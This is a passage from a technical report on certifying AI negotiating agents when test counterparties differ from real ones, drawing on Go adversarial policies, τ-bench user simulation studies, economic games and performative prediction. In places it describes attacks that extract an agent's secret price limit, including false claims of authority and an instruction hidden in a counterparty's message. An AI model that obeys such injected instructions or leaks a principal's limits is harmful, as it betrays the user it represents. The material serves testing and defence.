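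As with the zero-failure rule, noise in each seller's measured leak rate requires a further allowance. It is often simpler to tune on one group of sellers and test on another. After any amount of tuning, 59 new sellers without a violation certify that the share of violating sellers is at most 5%. Tuning ten settings and certifying on the same sellers takes 311 sellers. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes that scenario bounds can be conservative and that sampling the risk directly can be worthwhile when samples are easy to obtain. The scenario approach is more useful when every seller is expensive to recruit and the company cannot set any aside for a separate test.

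### Choosing counterparties that need different responses

Another way to look for bad cases is to choose counterparties that differ from one another. Research on *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met, has produced methods for generating diverse training partners. A tester could also use these methods to build an evaluation sample.

In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that partners can behave differently without changing an agent's *best response*, the behaviour that scores highest with them. In their example, an agent and its partner score when both reach the same landmark. Several partners may take very different routes to landmark A, but the best response to each is to go to A. An agent trained only with these partners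 would do badly with one that heads for landmark B.

*Best-response diversity* measures the differences that matter. The method trains a set of partners and a best response to each, then pairs every partner with every best response. It favours sets in which intended pairs score highly and mismatched pairs score poorly, which suggests that the partners need different responses.

In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) define the ideal that such methods should approach. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. An agent that could play every policy in the set and always recognised which one its partner required would do as well as possible with any partner.

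Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, looks for a chosen number of members. It trains pairs of partners and responses, and requires each response to score higher with its own partner than any other response does with that partner. Mismatched pairs can still score well, as long as the intended pair scores higher. This matters in a game where two players earn 8 or 10 points for meeting at the same corner of a grid but 6 points for some combinations of different corners. Older methods missed some of the game's four responses because they penalised the 6-point combinations, while L-BRDiv found all four. In a harder game with six ways to collect three objects, it found five in three of four runs and four in the other.

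The guarantee applies to the true coverage set, and the algorithm only makes it likely that the agent will learn many of the set's members. It cannot confirm that it has found them all. The experiments measure robustness as the average score with a set of hand-written test partners, so an agent can score highly and still do very poorly with one of them. Even the best response to a partner may achieve little if that partner refuses to cooperate.

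Certifying a fixed agent adds another problem, because sellers with the same best response can have very different values of v(c). The best response to every seller who tries to extract the price limit is to keep it secret. Selecting for best-response diversity would count a clumsy question and a convincing false claim of authority as nearly the same, although an agent might resist the first and give in to the second. A tester would do better to choose sellers that make the agent fail in different ways.

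Training with diverse partners does not ensure good results with new ones, even in cooperative tasks. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) generated partners for a cooking game with several diversity methods, including the two above, and used them to train agents that adapt from the history of an interaction. When tested with hand-written partners held out from training, the agents often did worse than random baselines and did not improve over time. This result may reflect the learning methods more than the choice of partners.

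### A trained opponent against a superhuman Go program

An experiment with the board game Go showed how much the worst counterparty can differ from ordinary ones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. An early version had beaten ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo.

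KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and only on the adversary's own moves. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training began with weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

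The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games early and won 99.9% of games against a version that did not search ahead. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against the protected program and obtained an adversary that won in a new way, by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

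| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing rule and the others for KataGo without it. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

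Human amateurs beat the adversary at Go. A behavioural distance based on playing strength would have placed it among weak players, whom KataGo could be expected to beat every time, so the covering bound would have been badly wrong. An average over ordinary opponents would also have given no warning, because KataGo had been in public use since 2019 and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

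A Go expert on the team also learned to exploit the weakness by studying game records, and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against.

### Defences that stopped only known attacks

KataGo's developers began training the program on positions from the ring attack in December 2022. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against an updated network with a small amount of search. After more training against that network, the adversary won 47% of games when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

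Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third was a program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

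| Defence | Search per move | Best new adversary's win rate at that search level |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. After the nine rounds, a new adversary trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

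Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. A program can therefore pass a test made up entirely of known attacks and still lose to a small variation on one of them. Most of the new adversaries used other versions of the ring attack, which anyone who understood the original could easily have recognised. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

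Later work has looked for faster ways to find weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations in which a multi-agent system does badly. For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training an attacker and a defender together improved the defender's results on tests it had not trained on. These methods can make an agent more robust, but a failed search for weaknesses does not set an upper limit on the worst value.

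A successful search gives a lower bound on the worst value. If an adversarial tester obtains the purchasing agent's price limit in 40% of negotiations, the worst value is at least about 40%, allowing for sampling error. The covering bound from the original test was 65%, with L = 1 and sellers who may ask about the budget in every message. If the smoothness assumption is correct, the worst value is therefore between about 40% and 65%. If the tester instead reached 80%, the assumption would be false, so adversarial testing is also a good check on L.

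### Choosing between worst-case and average-case certificates

A worst-case certificate suits a company that a single leak could ruin, or one whose sellers may look for weaknesses. The Go games are an example of the second case. Once the ring attack was public, players used it against several other programs, and average performance against earlier opponents would have predicted the results of those games poorly.

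However, a worst-case limit holds only if the assumptions about L and r do, and these are very hard to defend for an agent that converses freely. Under defensible assumptions, the limit will often be 100%. It may also fail to distinguish between agents. If some seller could talk any language-model agent into revealing its negotiating limit, every such agent would have a worst value near 100%, whether it leaks in 1% of ordinary negotiations or 20%, while an agent that refuses to negotiate would score perfectly.

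An average-case certificate avoids these problems and is the relevant measure when losses add up. At a leak rate of 5.8%, a company with 10,000 negotiations a year expects 580 leaks. A seller who takes part in only one negotiation can add at most one leak to that total. Using the whole testing budget to find that seller would be a mistake unless other sellers could copy its method.

Tseng and colleagues use definitions of robustness that lie between the two. They ask whether an opponent can make the program commit blunders that a human would avoid, and how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that wins. A company could similarly report the highest leak rate that skilled testers achieved with a stated budget and number of attempts. This would distinguish an agent that fails within an hour from one that withstands a month of attacks, which a pure worst-case limit would not. The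 figure would cover only the testers and methods the company tried, so an easier attack might still exist.

For most purchasing agents, the average-case certificate is more useful, with adversarial testing alongside it. Where a single failure would be ruinous, limiting the damage is usually easier than proving that no seller can cause the failure. Suppose a separate program rejects any purchase above a limit that the company sets €500 above the price it expects to pay. A seller who learns the limit can raise the price by at most €500 on that order, even if v(c) is 100%.

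## How far test counterparties have differed from real ones

Every bound for an unrepresentative sample depends on how far the tested counterparties differ from those in deployment. A company that tests its purchasing agent on simulated sellers could assume a limit on that difference. Researchers have started to measure it instead, usually by having people and language models play the same role opposite the same agent.

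### People and simulated customers on τ-bench

τ-bench is a test for customer-service agents. The agent handles a customer's request to an airline or an online shop, and can look up and change records in a database. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. A conversation counts as a success if the agent leaves the database in the expected state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people recruited online and kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the 165 tasks and the scoring the same. Three separate groups of people each worked through all the tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

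A high v(c) is bad in the seller example, so the equivalent here is the agent's probability of failure. The agent failed in 36.4% of conversations with people and 22.2% of conversations with the most lenient simulator. If the human participants are the deployment population, the representativeness error for that simulator is 14.2 percentage points. The standard error of the human figure is about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A typical simulator had a smaller gap.

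Simulated customers made the agent's work easier mainly by giving it more information in a more orderly way. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also suggested alternatives more often, in 19.1% of its messages compared with 8.4% of people's. Zhou and colleagues counted these suggestions by matching words, so the figures do not show how customers reacted to particular mistakes by the agent.

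The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four models sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the service agent.

The human participants were also playing assigned roles, not seeking refunds of their own. They lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had not followed the instructions or had filled in the survey carelessly. An author checked 51 of the model's decisions and considered 6 of the 15 rejected conversations acceptable. This filter may have removed some of the confused or impatient people who differ most from simulated customers, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than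 the study found.

The automatic score also often disagreed with people's judgements of whether the agent had succeeded. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the score counted as failures, and that 33% of the scored successes were failures or only partial successes. A certificate based on the score would therefore be weak evidence of whether customers got what they wanted, even if the company tested the agent with real customers.

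### Resembling people and predicting results

Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulator's realism in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four compare the simulator's behaviour with people's: style, how the customer provides information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each behavioural measure is twice the smaller of the simulator's and people's rates, divided by the sum of the two. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) = 0.48, or 48 out of 100. The fifth score compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards.

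The sixth is based on the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, a tester groups tasks by difficulty, takes the absolute difference between the success rates with simulated and real users at each level, and averages these differences. Differences in opposite directions do not cancel, so the calibration error is never smaller than the difference in overall success rates.

The best simulator scored 76.0 on the index, while the three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. However, the index is a poor guide to how well a simulator predicts the agent's results:

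| Customer | Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 33.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index of the 31 simulators, but its results matched the human results as closely as different human groups matched each other. GPT-5.1 behaved more like a person but had twice the calibration error. A certificate concerns v(c), so a company should choose simulated sellers that produce the right leak rate, even if their messages sound artificial. But this agreement holds for one agent, and a simulator that produces the right results for the wrong reasons may not do so for the agent's next version.

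Instructing a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not consistently more realistic either.

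### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks. They first varied only the model that played the customer. Over 115 tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom completed 4 of 18 tasks. To choose the 18, they ran every candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and took three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50.0% with the simulated customer. With US participants, it was 45.2%.

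The simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0% of participants. The calibration error was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the average success rates with simulated customers and US participants.

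This is compatible with the finding that simulators make τ-bench easier on average, because a simulator can make tasks too easy overall and still make some too hard. Seshadri and colleagues also found that the average success rate was 4.8 points higher with simulated customers than with real ones.

Some of the apparent harshness probably comes from sorting tasks by only five simulated runs, since an agent that fails all five might succeed on a sixth. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks, those with no successes in five runs would have an average success probability of 14%, and those with three successes would average 57%. Even a perfect simulator would then seem 14 points too harsh on the hardest tasks and 3 points too lenient on the moderate ones. This effect, *regression to the mean*, could explain nearly half of the 30.8-point gap on the hardest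 tasks but very little of the 21-point gap on the moderate ones. Across all six levels, it would produce a calibration error of 8.6 points.

The same problem affects a test of the simulator's instructions. When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated customers to be less polite, average success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They interpret this as sensitivity to the instructions. But under the same assumption about success probabilities, about 11 tasks would also change level between two sets of five runs with identical instructions. A company that wants to know which sellers or purchases its simulation gets wrong needs many more than five runs of each, or separate runs for sorting and measuring.

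Simulation can also mislead developers about why an agent fails. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who relied on simulation might improve the agent's handling of clear requests and neglect unclear or incomplete ones.

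### Different groups of people

The representativeness error depends on which people the agent will serve. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 participants in each of eight groups, defined by country or by dialect and age, and 22 in a ninth. The table compares the agent's success rate with some of these groups to its average of 50.0% with simulated counterparties.

| Participants | Success rate | Difference from simulation |
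|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | +0.6 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | −10.6 points |
| The same, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | −16.6 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | −3.8 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | −6.5 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | −6.3 points |

The simulated average would have been almost exactly right for a shop whose customers all spoke Standard American English, but 5 points too high if half of them had spoken African American Vernacular English. An overall simulation error figure is therefore useful only for a deployment population similar to the one in the study.

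The difference between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The figure for the older group comes from the 22 participants in the smallest sample, so its standard error is at least 5 points. The researchers compared White speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, so they could not fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

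When the instructions gave the simulated customer an Indian name and said it came from Mumbai, the simulation became more accurate at individual difficulty levels, with the calibration error for Indian participants falling by 7.9 points. But average success rose to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% among people. A company would have to decide which of these measures matters for its certificate before it could call the new simulator an improvement.

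### Language models in economic games

Customer-service tasks involve little conflict of interest, so they are less relevant to a purchasing agent than tests of whether language models bargain and cooperate as people do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models in five sets of games with published human results.

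In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate, and each earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does. In the public goods game, players contribute points to a shared pool that benefits everyone. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the division. In the naming game, players meet in pairs and try to agree on a name.

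| Behaviour | Human result | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20% to 50% | 0 of 12 |
| First contribution to the public good | 50% of the player's points | 8 of 11 |
| Tenth contribution | 15% of the player's points | 0 of 11 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 40 points | 1 of 12 |
| Gift in the dictator game | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Players settle on a shared name | Always | 10 of 12 |
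| Committed minority needed to change the name | 21% to 25% of players | 0 of 7 |

Bin Tareaf set the margins for a match in advance, at 10 points for contributions and 5 for offers and gifts, and required the 90% confidence interval of the difference to lie within them. For the naming game, the table gives the number of models that formed a convention in most runs. In another game, players choose a number from 11 to 20. This game has no single human target, so the comparison covers the full distribution of choices. The largest of the four Qwen3 models came closest to people.

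Most models began the public goods game much as people do. People then contribute less over time, but seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three did not change. A company that compared real and simulated sellers only on their opening offers could therefore miss most of the difference in a long negotiation.

Bin Tareaf also tested whether models respond to alternatives outside the deal. In a version of the ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting it. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at 40. Another accepted every offer, including offers of 10. Simulated sellers who behaved like this would accept very low prices even if they could sell elsewhere for more, which would make a purchasing agent look like an excellent negotiator.

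Average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Listing the two actions in the opposite order in the instructions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for one model, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same. But changes in presentation that added no information had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as telling a player to be selfish, had one in 56 of 111.

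These results come from small models that run on a single consumer graphics card, so they are weak evidence about current leading models. The models also played against copies of themselves, and might cooperate more or less with a different partner. The human results are mostly averages from Western participants, many of them university students.

### Stable rankings and stable scores

A change of counterparties can alter an agent's score without altering its rank among competing agents, or alter its rank without altering its score. Researchers can test this by rerunning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with different opponents. In the second tournament, published in 1980, 63 programs played each other, and the winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving,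 reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat had the highest average score, 2.878 points per move, and won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen averaged 2.861 and won 31%, so Axelrod's single tournament could easily have had a different winner.

Knight and colleagues then added every possible group of one to four strategies from a pool of 209 that had not been in the original tournament. This produced 78,760,605 tournaments.

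| Strategies added | Tournaments | Share won by tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% |

The shares do not follow a steady trend, but tit for tat remained the most frequent winner. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the number of tournaments suggests, because even with four additions, 63 of the 67 programs are the original ones. The total variation distance from the original field is therefore 6%, and since scores range from 0 to 5 points per move, no program's average score can change by more than 0.3 points per move.

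Larger changes to the field had a greater effect on the ranking. When Knight and colleagues combined the original programs with the full pool, for a total of 272, Borufsen's program was the best of the original 63 but came only 16th overall, and tit for tat finished even lower. The average score of Borufsen's program fell by about 4%, from 2.861 to 2.735. A certificate that it would score above 2.7 would still have been true in the new field, but a claim that it was among the best two would have been false.

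The original field favoured tit for tat partly because entrants knew it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the 63 programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. Any evaluation that invites volunteers after publishing earlier results could attract a similarly unusual group.

Knight and colleagues also kept the original opponents but reversed each intended move with a probability of 1%, or about three errors in an average match. Average cooperation fell to 65%. Borufsen's program came 10th, ahead of tit for tat, which copies accidental defections and can start a long exchange of retaliation. Noise changes v(c) for each opponent but not the mix of opponents, so a tester could not correct for it by reweighting the original results.

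A purchasing company can choose between agents using only their ranking, but it needs accurate scores to certify one. Suppose two agents leak to 1% and 2% of simulated sellers but to 10% and 20% of real ones. The company would pick the right agent from the simulation, but a certificate that this agent leaks to at most 2% of sellers would be false. As the two aircraft encounter models showed, agreement on a ranking is weak evidence that a bound from either test population applies in deployment.

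### When a pessimistic test gives a valid bound

If a company can't make its simulated sellers realistic, it could try to make them worse than real ones, since an upper bound from an overly harsh test is still valid. The company then only needs to know that the simulated sellers are worse, not by how much.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Dylan Liu (2026) built a deliberately harsh counterparty for SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a user. The benchmark has 252 situations, each with seven tactics. If the agent reveals the worst terms its user would accept, the scripted counterparty offers exactly those terms and refuses to improve them. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit such a limit even when they know it.

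The script makes it easy to measure how much an agent loses by leaking the user's limit. A simple rule-based agent obtained on average 70% of the gain available beyond the limit, but none when it followed the same strategy and added a sentence revealing the limit. This is the most a leak can lose in a single deal, provided that the agent never accepts terms worse than the limit, because a real counterparty could at worst also take the whole gain. The test's pessimism about this loss therefore follows from the rules of the negotiation and needs no data about real counterparties.

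The benchmark does not provide a similar bound on how often an agent leaks. Across 17 language models, the agent revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. A real seller might draw out more leaks by asking more skilful questions or persisting beyond the benchmark's maximum of ten turns. Responding harshly to a leak does not make one more likely. Harshness could even reduce the number of leaks, because the scripted counterparty walks away after repeated unrealistic proposals, leaving the agent fewer opportunities to reveal anything.

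A test population is pessimistic enough if a tester can pair every negotiation in deployment with one in the test, with nothing left over in either mix, so that v is at least as high on the test side of each pair. The mean and the D-weighted violation share are then both at least as high in the test as in deployment. If only the mean matters, v can be lower on the test side of some pairs, as long as other pairs make up the difference.

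If the purchasing company tested only probing sellers, for example, M(E) would be 15%, compared with a deployment rate of 5.8%. With that margin, the 15% bound would remain true even if sellers who always obtain the limit unexpectedly replaced other sellers in 9.8% of the agent's negotiations. The company would still need to add an allowance for sampling error.

How harsh a test is also depends on the agent. In the benchmark, hiding an instruction to the agent in the counterparty's message was the most effective tactic on average, but another tactic was more effective against 9 of the 17 models. A company that built its harsh test around the hidden instruction would therefore test many agents less harshly than it intended. The Go program that defeated KataGo is a more extreme case, since human amateurs could beat it.

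The τ-bench results show that a test can be pessimistic for only part of a population. Customers simulated by GPT-4o were harsher than US participants on the hardest tasks but more lenient on moderate ones. Their average results were slightly pessimistic for speakers of Standard American English but optimistic for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a conservative result for the first group would have given false assurance about the second.

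The four specialised simulators in the study by Zhou and colleagues were unintentionally pessimistic: the agent did worse with them than with people. Their results would therefore give a valid lower bound on that agent's success with the human participants. But if the agent did worse because the simulators followed instructions poorly, another agent that copes well with confused customers might do better with them than with terse, impatient people, and the bound would be false for that agent. To confirm that a simulated population is pessimistic, a company can test its agent with a random sample of real sellers and put a confidence bound on the average difference between the real and simulated results, using the same pairs that it would use to correct the simulation.

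### Which results measure the representativeness error

Only the human comparisons on τ-bench measure M(D) − M(E) directly, because they test the same agent on the same tasks with both populations. In these studies, D consists of paid participants playing a role, so applying the measured error to real customers means assuming that both groups would produce similar results. The calibration errors limit the size of the representativeness error when both populations have the same mix of tasks.

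Bin Tareaf also compares language models with people, but measures how the players behave, not what results a separate agent gets when dealing with them. A tester could use such data to estimate the behavioural distance in the Wasserstein bound, but would still need the constant L to convert that distance into an error in v.

The reconstructed tournaments, the comparison of tactics in SovereignNegotiation-Bench and the 9-point range between simulating models show only how sensitive results are to the choice of counterparties. Two test populations that give different results cannot both match deployment, but populations that give similar results may all share the same error. Most of the general-purpose simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested made the agent look better than it was with people, so a company that tested with several of them could have found close agreement on a success rate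 that was too high.

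## What happens when behaviour changes after the evaluation

A certificate describes an agent and a market at the time of the test. It can become false later because the agent meets a different mix of counterparties, which changes D, or because the same counterparties get different results, which changes v(c). D changes when sellers choose whom to deal with, and v(c) changes when they learn the agent's habits. If the agent behaves differently outside tests, v(c) in use also differs from what the company measured. Software updates can change both D and v(c).

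### Counterparties that choose the agent

Suppose the purchasing company publishes its certificate, and probing sellers start seeking out the certified agent because they now know a machine does the buying. The other sellers come as often as before, and the leak rate for each type of seller stays the same.

| How often probing sellers come, compared with before | Their share of negotiations | Leak rate | Leaks, where there used to be 1,000 negotiations |
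|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | 5.8% | 58 |
| Twice | 46% | 7.9% | 103 |
| Three times | 56% | 9.3% | 148 |
| Five times | 68% | 10.8% | 238 |

Only D has changed, so the leak rates by type are still correct and the company can reweight them. The overall rate can never exceed 15%, the rate for probing sellers, but the number of leaks has no upper limit. If the certificate had allowed for any seller becoming up to twice as common, its limit would have been 10.2%, ignoring sampling error, and would still hold after probing sellers had tripled their visits.

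Selection within a type does more damage because the company cannot see it. In the earlier example, a quarter of probing sellers are skilled negotiators who get the price limit 36% of the time. If these negotiators alone came three times as often, the leak rate would rise to 9.7%, although total business would grow by just 15%. If a certificate states a very low leak rate, however, sellers may instead decide that probing is a waste of time, and an upper limit on that rate would then remain valid.

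Selection can happen even if nobody reads a certificate. Suppose the company buys the same product repeatedly, and a seller who obtains the limit returns for the next order, while otherwise the company draws a new seller from D. The expected leak rate in the second negotiation is the original mean plus the variance of v between sellers. That variance adds only 0.4 percentage points in the running example. In the market where 3% of sellers always succeed, the rate rises from 3% to 5.9% in the second negotiation and passes 50% by the 23rd, because a seller who always succeeds keeps returning once the company has drawn it.

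*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the same variance term for agents that learn to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of b, and defecting gives a player c more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Each agent cooperates with its own fixed probability during an episode and adjusts that probability afterwards. Under one rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each agent meets a new partner drawn from the population.

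Cooperating in the first of two rounds lowers an agent's payoff by c but leads to more cooperative partners in the second, which raises its payoff by b times the variance of cooperation rates in the population. Cooperating in the second round lowers its payoff by c again, with no later benefit. Agents therefore learn to cooperate more only if b × variance exceeds 2c. With b = 20 and c = 1, the variance has to exceed 0.1. If half the agents cooperate 10% of the time and half 90%, the variance is 0.16, so cooperation rises. If everyone cooperates 50% of the time, the mean is the same but the variance is zero, so cooperation falls. Russell and colleagues prove that agents end up defecting if pairs always stay together or always separate, since an agent's behaviour then has no effect on whom it meets.

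D therefore depends on the agent. In the mixed population, the second-round partners of an agent that always cooperates cooperate 66% of the time, compared with 50% for those of an agent that always defects. A company that estimates D from the records of its previous agent, or of its human buyers, may therefore have the wrong D for the new agent. The model is theoretical, with fixed rules for changing partners and no published certificates, so it supports the mechanism but not any particular size of effect.

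A company can prevent part of this selection by assigning sellers at random to the agent or to human buyers. Sellers can still choose whether to approach the company, but not which buyer they get.

### Counterparties that learn the agent's habits

Suppose the hard-bargaining sellers discover that the agent mentions its limit when they ask to split the price into instalments. Their share of the business stays the same, so D does not change, but their leak rate v(c) rises. If it rose from 3% to 15%, the overall leak rate would rise from 5.8% to 9.4%. Reweighting the original results could not have predicted this, because no test seller knew to ask for instalments.

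*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory of such responses. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. For the purchasing agent, let D[a] be the distribution of seller behaviour that results when the company deploys version a. Because D[a] describes behaviour rather than individual sellers, a seller who changes tactics counts as a change in the distribution.

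A version is *performatively stable* if no other version would do better against the seller behaviour it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other version would do better when each is judged after sellers have adapted to it. A stable version may not exist. Suppose version A leaks to 2% of sellers who claim authority and 20% of those who ask about instalments, and these rates are reversed for version B. Sellers use whichever tactic works against the current version, so the other version always does better in a test on current sellers, leaking to only 2% of them. Each time the company switches, the new version's leak rate soon rises to 20%.

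#### The stability condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable version if the market responds gently enough. The condition uses three constants:

- ε limits how strongly behaviour responds, so that the Wasserstein distance between D[a] and D[a′] is at most ε times the distance between the two versions' settings;
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when either the settings or the data change;
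- γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the settings change.

If ε < γ/β, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable version by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. If it is 0.9, more than a third of the distance could remain after ten rounds. If ε ≥ γ/β, or the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining may never settle.

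In a simple example, the agent's caution a and the sellers' persistence are both measured from 0 to 1. The loss is half the squared difference between them, because too little caution causes leaks and too much loses deals. Sellers respond with a persistence of 0.4 + 0.5a, so β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.5. If the agent starts with no caution, successive retraining raises a to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on towards 0.8, which is stable.

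Suppose persistent sellers also waste staff time, which adds 0.2 times their persistence to the loss. Retraining still leads to a caution of 0.8, because each round takes the sellers' current persistence as given. The loss at that level is 0.16, but a caution of 0.4 would provoke less persistence and reduce the loss to 0.14. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal versions, but in this example their bound is larger than the whole scale. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a worse case, in which retraining satisfies the stability condition and converges to the version with the highest loss after sellers respond.

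#### What a certificate at a stable point would mean

With a stable version, the company can sample sellers who have already responded to the agent. If nothing else changes, E then matches D and the bounds for random samples apply. The certificate would certify that this version leaks at most b in the market its deployment has produced, but b could still be high, and another version could do better.

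The certificate requires only that sellers have finished responding. A company could certify an unstable version in a settled market, but it would then have a reason to replace that version, and the replacement would change the market again. Retraining a stable version on current data produces the same agent, so routine retraining does not invalidate the certificate.

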